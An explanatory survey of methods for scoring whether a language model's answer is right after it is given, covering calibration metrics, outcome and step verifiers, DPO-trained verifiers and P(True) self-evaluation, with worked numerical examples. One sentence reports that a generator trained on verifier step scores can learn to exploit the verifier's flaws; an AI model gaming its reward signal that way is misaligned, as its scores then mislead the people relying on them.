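# Estimating whether a language model's answer is right by checking it afterwards: verifiers, critics, classifiers and self-evaluation

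## What does it mean to check a model's answer after it is given?

Post-hoc estimation is the practice of scoring a language model's answer, after the model has produced it, for how likely the answer is to be right. It is needed because a model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, a model can write "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", and nothing in the prose warns the reader. To produce the score, another model, a small trained classifier, or the same model with a new prompt reads the answer and returns a number, called the post-hoc estimate.

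As a language model writes, it computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. This is different from the probability that its answer is right, which needs a separate estimate.

### How a model samples an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes the question and everything written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and starts the next step. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is, and Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, write the rule as

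p(next token) = softmax(logits / T)

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the most likely token has a probability of 0.67. That probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. At T = 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same question gets the same answer every time.

At temperatures above zero, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. In an extreme case from Wu and colleagues, the small open model Qwen3-4B solved a competition problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7, and in none at 0.9. Picking out a correct solution at 0.7 would have required a way to tell it from the 1,022 incorrect ones.

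### Why the probability of the wording is not enough

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of that exact wording, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The model names Paris with probability 0.9, though no single wording has a probability above 0.5. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the same effect in GPT-3. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" the higher probability when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

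Length also distorts the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.36 for a 20-token answer and about 0.006 for a 100-token answer. A common fix, used in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This removes the direct effect of length but leaves other distortions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured token-level certainty in five open models and found it systematically higher on digits, symbols and punctuation than on ordinary words, and higher on the later pieces of a word than on its first piece. So an answer full of numerals can look certain for reasons that have little to do with whether the numerals are right.

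Kuhn and colleagues deal with paraphrase by adding up the probabilities of phrasings that mean the same thing. This is the first step towards semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) later applied the measure to made-up answers. But even a perfect sum gives only how often the model will assert something, and models reproduce factual errors from their training text, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) reports. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may assert it nine times in ten.

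### The checking scheme

A checker usually takes a question and an answer sampled from the generator, and returns a score, normally between 0 and 1. Evaluating these scores requires a set of answers graded 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Checkers come in three broad kinds. A verifier takes the question and the proposed answer and outputs a score for correctness. Much later work follows the verifier for school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). A critic describes in words what is wrong with the answer, and a score must then be derived from that description or from a verdict at its end. A correctness classifier is trained on one model's graded answers to predict when that model will be right, and it may use the question, the answer or the model's internal activations as input. These kinds overlap. Cobbe and colleagues trained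 their verifier on graded solutions, like a correctness classifier, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called P(True) in which the generator serves as its own verifier.

Unlike all of these methods, counting agreement samples many answers and measures the share that match, without examining any of them for errors. Asking for a percentage also differs, because the model generates the number as text. Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that such a number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual state. In practice, the choice of method often depends on access. Many commercial models have interfaces that hide logits and activations, which rules out any classifier that needs them.

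### One answer or the whole question

When a model's answers are sampled at random, the probability that a particular answer is right differs from the probability that the model will get the question right. If a model solves a question in 60% of its attempts, the ideal forecast for the question is 0.6, but the ideal score for any one answer is 1 or 0, because that answer is either right or wrong. At temperature zero, the two probabilities are the same. Kadavath and colleagues call the forecast P(IK), for "probability that I know".

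Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show that whether one sampled answer is right can be a poor guide to the model's chance of solving the problem. They predicted the chance that the open model Qwen3-8B would solve each problem in a mathematics test at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154. Predictions from an imperfect hidden-state probe (a small classifier reading the model's activations), trained to forecast the success rate, had an error of 0.013.

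Checking an answer takes longer than forecasting whether the model will get it right, because the answer has to be produced first, but it provides more information. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before solving separated successes from failures no better than chance. After solving, its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 79% of the time. The gain was modest for factual recall, where there is probably less working to review.

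### What a score is for

According to Wang and Zhang, a system can respond to a low score by abstaining from answering, calling in an external check, passing the question to a stronger model, or handing the case to a human expert. Scores can also be used to choose among samples. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score, a procedure now known as best-of-N.

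When a system chooses among candidate answers to the same question, only the order of their scores matters. Suppose the right answer to one question scores 0.3 and the wrong one 0.1, while the right answer to another scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.7. Best-of-N gets both questions right, even though 0.7 is far too high a probability for a wrong answer that the checker can tell from the right one. Suppose instead that the system has a single answer to each question and releases only those that score above 0.5. It withholds the right answer to the first question, and it releases the wrong answer to the second if that is the one it sampled. Abstaining applies one threshold to answers to different questions, so a given score has to mean the same thing for every question.

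How much it has to mean depends on how one sets the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues propose a grading rule with an explicit target t: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and only answers with better than a 90% chance are worth giving. To follow the rule a system needs p itself, as a probability. Handing cases to a person has the same structure, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats it as weighing confidence against explicit costs. If a wrong action costs $100 and a review by a reliable person costs $5, acting alone is cheaper only when p is above 0.95.

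With graded data, a system can set a cut-off using scores that aren't probabilities. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) accepts any kind of score. It measures the error rate at each cut-off on a graded set, adds a margin for sampling error, and keeps the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target error rate. The scores must still rank answers sensibly across questions, and new questions must resemble the graded ones. The second condition fails easily. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that raw model confidence can become unreliable when the subject matter changes.

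### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Write s for an answer's score and c for its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Scores are calibrated if, for every value q, a share q of the answers scored q are right:

P(c = 1 | s = q) = q

Of the answers scored 0.8, that is, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. One sorts the N answers into groups, called bins, with similar scores, and averages the gaps:

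ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in bin / N) × |mean score in bin − share right in bin|

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s − c)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties:

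AUROC = P(s of right > s of wrong) + ½ · P(s of right = s of wrong)

A value of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Five answers are enough to see these measures disagree. The right-hand columns show what happens when one halves every score.

| Score | Outcome | Squared difference | Halved score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| 0.8 | right | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.3600 |
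| 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 0.4 | right | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.6400 |
| 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| **Mean (Brier)** | | **0.162** | | **0.2805** |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer scores higher in all but one, where it has 0.4 and the wrong answer has 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score keeps the order, so the AUROC stays the same. The Brier score worsens from 0.162 to about 0.28, and scoring everything 0.5 would get 0.25. If the five were candidates for a single question, best-of-N would return the same one before and after the halving. A system that abstains below 0.5 would release three answers, two of them right, using the original scores, and none using the halved scores.

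ECE is less stable because it depends on how the predictions are binned. For the original five scores, it is 0.02 with everything in one bin, 0.14 with a split at 0.5, and 0.34 with each answer in its own bin. Larger samples reduce this effect but don't remove it. Papers also bin differently, so small differences in ECE between them mean little. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen bins of equal width.

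ECE also has a deeper defect, which the Brier score avoids. If an answer's true chance of being right is q, a score of s earns an expected squared penalty of

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when s equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule: the honest probability is the best one to report. (The leftover q(1 − q) is the penalty that even a perfect forecast for a question incurs when one grades it against single answers, 0.24 for the question solved 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that subtracting its average turns the expected Brier score for answers into the one for forecasts.) ECE has no such property. In a simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a scorer that gave every answer 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

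Confidence signals with similar expected calibration error (ECE) can differ greatly in resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between high-scored and low-scored answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043 for three signals, a difference that could be due to chance, though each signal covered a somewhat different set of questions. Yet agreement among samples had more than double the resolution of stated confidence.

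AUROC can also mislead when answers to many questions are pooled, because a scorer can raise it just by separating easy questions from hard ones. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a scorer given only the difficulty of each question reached an AUROC of 0.83, though it could not have chosen between two answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the first question, nine answers are right and all ten score 1; on the second, one is right and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5.

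Real scores can be well calibrated yet poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of score on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The best calibrated score, a 0 or 1 that the model gives its own answer, had an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling, but it ranked the right answer above a wrong one to the same question in only 52.2% of pairs. P(True) had a higher ECE, 0.030, but ranked the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs. In Zhou and colleagues' newer tests, on Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 models, every measure of token certainty was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at identifying its right answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, identifying right answers was close to chance. For best-of-N, a checker's AUROC within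 questions is therefore more useful than a pooled figure, which may mostly reflect which questions were easy.

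## How does a trained verifier score sampled solutions?

Most trained verifiers still follow a method that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI developed for school mathematics in 2021. They sampled many solutions from a generator, graded each by its final answer, and trained another language model to predict the grades. Their models, versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), were far weaker than today's, so their accuracy figures are out of date.

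### Training on graded solutions

The team paid people to write GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. One asks how much Jeff gets if he and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. After finetuning (further training) on GSM8K's written solutions, the 175B model correctly set up 5x = 100, but then wrongly gave x as 25 and Jeff's share as 100 dollars. A single mistake like that ruins a solution, and these models had no mechanism for going back to correct it.

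The training procedure has three steps:

1. Finetune the generator for two epochs, or passes through the training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer alone.
3. Train the verifier for one epoch on these labelled solutions, about 750,000 in all.

The generator trains for only two epochs to keep its samples varied, because a verifier can't pick a correct solution that isn't among them. Over 100 epochs, the 6B model's accuracy with a single answer kept rising. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, because the model became overconfident and its solutions too similar. The solutions also need to include the working. A 6B model scored 5.2% when finetuned to give only the final number, and 20.6% when finetuned to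 write out the steps.

The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. From then on the two are separate networks, so that training the verifier doesn't overtrain the generator.

### Turning a solution into a number

The verifier is an ordinary language model with a very small addition, called a scalar head. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token in the vocabulary for it. Two trained numbers, a gain g and a bias b, turn that token's logit z into a score:

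score = g · z + b

The other logits stay free for predicting text. Training reduces the average of (score − c)², where c is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. This is the same penalty as the Brier score. Its average is lowest when each score equals the probability that the solution is right, so a verifier with enough data and capacity should learn to output that probability. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, has the same property. Switching to it made a negligible difference.

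During this training, the verifier also kept learning to predict the text of the written solutions. The data had 100 sampled solutions for every written one, so the team repeated each written solution 100 times to get an equal mix. They then added the two losses. This worked better than training on the labels alone. They reasoned that a better model of how solutions read should help the verifier tell good ones from bad.

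The verifier is trained to predict, after every token, whether the whole solution will turn out to be right. A score halfway through therefore estimates the chance that a solution with this beginning will end in the right answer. Before the first token, the verifier has only the question, so the best possible score is the generator's success rate on that question, which is P(IK). In one hand-picked example from the paper, the score starts out uncertain and rises as a correct solution proceeds. In another, it falls, and ends very low after the solution gives total spending as $64 when the sum is 64 + 16 + 8 = $88. Only the score after the last token is used to rank finished solutions.

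Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that scores the solution after every token with one that makes a single prediction at the end. Scoring every token is a harder and noisier task, and that verifier learned more slowly at first. But it ended up performing better, and was still improving late in training, when the single-prediction verifier had begun to overfit. They suspect that the extra predictions encourage the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout rather than memorise final answers. Some of the advantage came from protection against overfitting, since dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, brought the single-prediction verifier to a similar level.

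### A small model with a verifier against a large one without

At test time the system used best-of-N with 100 solutions to each problem. With the full training set, the 6B generator and 6B verifier together slightly beat the finetuned 175B model answering once, a gain Cobbe and colleagues equate to making the model about 30 times larger. But writing and scoring 100 solutions with the 6B models takes, very roughly, seven times the arithmetic of writing one solution with the 175B model. OpenAI also reported that its best system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of 9-to-12-year-olds scored 60%.

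Verification didn't help with small training sets. OpenAI's explanation is that a verifier trained on too few problems memorises their final answers and learns little about reasoning. The 175B verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6B ones to outperform plain finetuning.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took the success of small verifiers as a sign that verifiers may often rely on coarse heuristics rather than thorough checking. The comparison alone doesn't prove this, since a large generator also produces more correct solutions, which makes any verifier's job easier. But a verifier much smaller than the generator could still improve on the generator's single answers, which gives their interpretation some support.

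### The fall after 400 samples

With the 6B models, accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample.

A verifier's rare mistakes are more likely to affect the result when it chooses from more samples. Suppose, for illustration, that one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every right one. The chance that a pool of N samples contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 10% for 100 samples, 33% for 400 and 96% for 3,200. A larger pool is also more likely to include a right solution, but that benefit runs out once most of the solvable problems have one.

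Taking the few highest-scoring solutions and returning their most common final answer improved results over returning the top solution alone. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. With voting, a wrong solution that gets an unusually high score is outvoted unless other high-scoring solutions share its answer.

A related method lets every sample vote, with its score as its weight:

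weight of an answer = sum of the scores of all solutions that end in it

The evidence for this method is mixed. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that it reduced errors on GSM8K by about one percentage point compared with taking the single top solution. Researchers on two later projects, described below, found no noticeable gain.

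### Right answers from bad reasoning

Grading a solution by its final answer is easy, but it counts the solution as right even if the working is wrong. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. Asked how many masks he uses in two days, their model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12. Such a solution would be labelled "right" in a verifier's training data despite the false statement in its working.

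In the DeepMind experiments, human raters found a reasoning error in about 11% of solutions that reached the right answer from a 70B model finetuned on written solutions, and in about 20% of such solutions from a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. The raters often disagreed, so both numbers are rough.

This much noise seems to have done limited harm. Uesato and colleagues trained a verifier on final-answer labels, but its predictions after each step matched human judgements of the steps more often (85%) than they matched those labels (77%), probably because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer independently. When this verifier chose the solutions, the rate of reasoning errors among right answers fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. The researchers warn that the effect may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

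On harder problems, flawed reasoning can reach the right answer quite often. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a small Qwen2.5-7B model solve geometry problems, most of which a reference solver had failed to solve. They took 195 problems with at least one right answer among the samples, picked a high-scoring solution with the right answer for each, and had GPT-5.4 check the derivation without seeing whether the answer was right. It found 12 derivations supported and rejected 181. A second model agreed with 33 of 34 verdicts, and human reviewers agreed with all 20 they looked at. The 195 solutions are not a random sample, and a stronger generator would presumably do better. Still, for a weak model on hard problems, a "right" label may mean little more than that the number matched, and a high score from a verifier trained on such labels doesn't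 show that the derivation is sound.

### A test of selection only

Cobbe and colleagues measured the share of test problems on which the chosen solution was right, but did not test whether the verifier's scores were calibrated. Even if the scores were calibrated for solutions drawn at random, the score of a solution chosen from 100 samples could be too high, because the highest of 100 noisy scores is more likely than most to be an overestimate.

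Uesato and colleagues also let the system abstain. They used a verifier trained on human labels for each step, and withheld the answers whose chosen solutions scored lowest. Withholding answers to 30% of questions reduced the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, and withholding half reduced it to 1.5%. The scores were therefore comparable enough across questions to help decide which answers to withhold. This doesn't show that the scores are probabilities, because the researchers set the cut-off to give the abstention rate they wanted.

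### Labelling each step

An outcome verifier is trained on final answers. A "wrong" label means that the solution contains a mistake somewhere. Most solutions to hard problems contain one, so the label carries little information. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to mark where the mistake was. Many papers call a verifier trained on such step labels a process reward model (PRM), and an outcome verifier an outcome reward model (ORM).

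The problems came from MATH, a much harder set than GSM8K, and the generator was a finetuned GPT-4 that wrote one step per line. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all the data they stopped at the first negative step. A positive step is correct and reasonable and makes progress, while a neutral one is ambiguous, or is acceptable but adds nothing. The published set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

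Most of these solutions were wrong but rated highly by the current verifier. Each was sure to contain at least one mistake that the verifier had missed, so labels for these solutions were especially useful. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

After the last token of each step, the verifier gives a probability p that the step is acceptable. The score for a solution with T steps is the product:

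solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Because the labels stop at the first error, each p can be read as the chance that a step is right if all the steps before it are. The product is then the chance that every step is right. Steps scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20 give a solution score of 0.19, so one low step score is enough to make the solution score low. The product also slightly lowers the scores of long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and thirty give 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made almost no difference to accuracy (77.6%, against 78.2% with the product).

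The system got 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems right by choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions to each. The step verifier beat both an outcome verifier and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting.

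Those two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with the large step verifier standing in for the human labellers. They trained three sets of small verifiers on identical solutions:

- one on a label for each step, from the large verifier
- one on a single label for the whole solution, also from the large verifier
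- one on whether the final answer matched

Step labels gave the best results, followed by the single label from the large verifier and then final-answer labels. The single label worked better than final-answer matching because it rejects right answers reached by bad reasoning. It worked less well than step labels because it doesn't show where the error is.

Step labels also helped when the verifier had many samples to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome verifier's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, much as Cobbe and colleagues had seen, while the step verifier's did not. The step verifier still made mistakes, such as accepting a solution to a problem about swapping coloured balls that counted 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10, and so gave the probability as 1/6 instead of 1/3.

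Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of verifier gave almost the same final-answer error rate on GSM8K, 14.8% with outcome labels and 14.1% with step labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale, which is plausible. Uesato's team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman's, and used easier problems.

The OpenAI paper gives one hint about calibration. When the large verifier stood in for human labellers, the team counted a step as wrong if the verifier gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative, because they had noticed a slight bias towards positive labels. Multiplying the step probabilities compounds this bias. If each step has a true 0.95 chance of being correct but the verifier gives 0.97, the score for a ten-step solution is 0.74 instead of 0.60.

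### Training on pairs of solutions

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changed both the training data and the loss. Cobbe and colleagues had collected all their solutions from one fixed generator. V-STaR samples 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds. It adds the correct solutions to the generator's training set for the next round and all the solutions to the verifier's. The generator improves from round to round, so its wrong solutions become more convincing and more useful for training a verifier.

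The verifier trains on pairs made of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, using a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(right) − r(wrong)), with r(y) = β · log(V(y) / G(y))

Here V(y) is the probability that the verifier gives to the text of solution y, G(y) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the same text, and β is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training raises V(y) for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. The system ranks candidates by V(y) itself.

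This kind of score is useful mainly for selecting among solutions to the same problem. The loss depends only on the difference between two such solutions' scores, so adding a constant to r for every solution to that problem would not change the loss. Training therefore gives no reason to expect scores to be comparable across problems, as they must be to decide when to abstain.

V-STaR worked well for selecting solutions. With Llama 2 and CodeLlama models of 7B and 13B parameters, it improved accuracy over earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. A verifier trained in Cobbe's style on the same data stopped being useful on GSM8K beyond four candidates. That comparison used LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, so it doesn't show which loss is better under full training. V-STaR's lead over majority voting shrank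 a little beyond 64 candidates. Majority voting can't be applied in programming, because two correct programs rarely match.

The same paper has a better way to measure best-of-k accuracy. Drawing k solutions, picking the top one and repeating is slow and noisy. Instead, one can sample N solutions once, sort them by score, and average over every possible subset of size k:

Best-of-k = [Σ from i = 0 to N − k of C(N − i − 1, k − 1) · αᵢ] / C(N, k)

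C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n, and αᵢ is 1 if the solution in position i is right and 0 if it is wrong, counting from zero. For example, suppose k = 2 and four sorted solutions are right, wrong, right and wrong. The top solution ranks higher in three of the six possible pairs, and the third solution ranks higher in one, so the accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

### Where step labels come from now

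Few teams can afford to label another dataset like PRM800K by hand. *SCAN* (2025) notes that manual labelling is very costly and that the cheaper alternative, labelling steps with rollouts, is noisy. In this method, which the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces to Math-Shepherd, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the right answer.

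Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this at scale for Alibaba's Qwen models. They ran eight completions from each step. A "hard" label counts the step as right if any of the eight succeeds, and a "soft" label is the fraction that succeed. They compared these rollout labels with labels from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and with the human labels in PRM800K. One test was best-of-8 on seven benchmarks. The other was ProcessBench, where the verifier has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

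| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Majority voting among the eight samples scored 66.2%. Every verifier scored below this, although a perfect choice among the samples would have scored 74.7%.

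Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor error-finding to the rollout labels. A capable model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one, so a rollout label measures how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, and only indirectly whether the step is correct. Best-of-8 evaluation hides this weakness because it gives full credit for a correct answer even when the working is flawed. They also found that many existing step verifiers tend to give their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests that these verifiers had shifted back towards judging outcomes.

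To address this, they kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge model agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a verifier trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Other methods try to get step scores from final-answer labels alone, but according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they often fail to locate the wrong step.

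### Reading the score off "Yes"

Many recent outcome verifiers do without a scalar head. The prompt contains the question and the solution, and training teaches the model to answer "Yes" if the final answer is right and "No" if it is wrong. The score comes from the probabilities of the first token of the reply. With two labels, the natural normalisation is

q = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The verifier of Yue and Qu works this way. It is a Qwen2.5-7B model that trained for one epoch on 31,701 labelled solutions, so the basic design is still that of 2021. (Generative verifiers write out an analysis before the verdict.)

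Yue and Qu then adjust the score by temperature scaling, which turns q into log-odds, divides by a constant τ, and turns the result back into a probability:

p = σ(log(q / (1 − q)) / τ)

They set τ to 1.5 and 1.75 using separate calibration data. At 1.5, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.81. Both values are above 1, which pulls scores towards 0.5, so the raw scores were too extreme. The adjustment doesn't change which answer best-of-N chooses, but it can change the result of a weighted vote, where the sizes of the scores matter.

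On 441 hard geometry problems, a single sample was right 24.2% of the time. At least one of 16 samples was right on 68.9% of the problems, but a vote weighted by the verifier's scores chose the right answer on only 38.0%. In most cases where the vote missed an available right answer, only one or two of the 16 samples had reached it, so choosing it depended most on the verifier's scores.

### Step scores during generation

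A step verifier can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the verifier scores them, and the system continues with only the best few. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied how often the verifier checks, from after every step, as in beam search, to only once at the end, as in best-of-N. Intermediate settings were often better. For a strong generator on MATH problems, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy, slightly more than checking every step, and used a quarter of the computation. A weaker model without special training in mathematics did best with a check at every step.

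Discarding partial solutions makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful, because a correct solution can be dropped before it is finished. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cite evidence that a wider beam search with noisy scores can lower accuracy, which is another form of the 400-sample problem. Their method picks steps at random, favoring those with better scores, then takes a majority vote over the finished solutions.

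They also use separate models to estimate whether the latest step is correct and whether the solution will eventually succeed, which rollout labels don't distinguish. The first model is the step verifier released by Zhang and colleagues, and the second was trained on ten rollouts from each partial solution. A step that only restates the problem can score well on correctness without bringing the solution closer to an answer.

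Developers also use step scores as rewards when training generators. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on such scores can learn to exploit the verifier's flaws without reasoning any better.

### Are step scores calibrated?

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) ran rollouts from partial solutions and compared the actual success rates with the scores of leading step verifiers, including the Qwen one. The scores were often too high, especially for weak generators and for competition problems harder than the verifier's training data. Part of the cause is that the verifier has no information about which model will finish the solution. A strong generator is more likely than a weak one to finish the same partial proof correctly, so no single score can be right for both.

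This hardly matters for best-of-N, but Park and colleagues also use the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

To have a 95% chance that at least one attempt is right (C = 0.95), a system needs 5 attempts if the success rate is 0.5 and 29 if it is 0.1. If the verifier's estimate is 0.5 but the true rate is 0.1, the system would stop after 5 attempts, with only a 41% chance that any of them is right.

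Temperature scaling wasn't enough to correct this, so Park and colleagues retrained the verifier's output layer to predict quantiles of the success rate measured by rollouts. The true rate should exceed the 10% quantile nine times in ten, so a system that uses that quantile to choose how many solutions to sample will usually sample enough. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also measures optimism separately from other errors. Alongside the usual Brier score, it reports a "Positive Brier" score, which penalises a step score only when it is above the measured success rate.

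## Can a model judge whether its own answer is true?

Training a verifier takes thousands of graded solutions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried a method that avoids this training. They asked the generator whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "True" as the score, which they called P(True). Their models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Apart from one brief experiment, they used only pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training in following instructions or holding a conversation. Most models in use today have had that further training, which tends to make P(True) less well calibrated.

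### From multiple choice to true or false

The argument for P(True) starts with multiple-choice questions, which the model answered with a letter. The largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. This held even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five worked examples. It had no noticeable correlation with accuracy across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on a task it was bad at.

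Answering by letter helps because "(B)" stays the same however the option is worded, which removes the problem of paraphrase. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which requires the model to write out the chosen option in full.

A model can do well at multiple choice by comparing the options, even if it can't tell whether any of them is right. To test whether models can tell, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration became much worse. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it five or twenty worked examples did not fix this.

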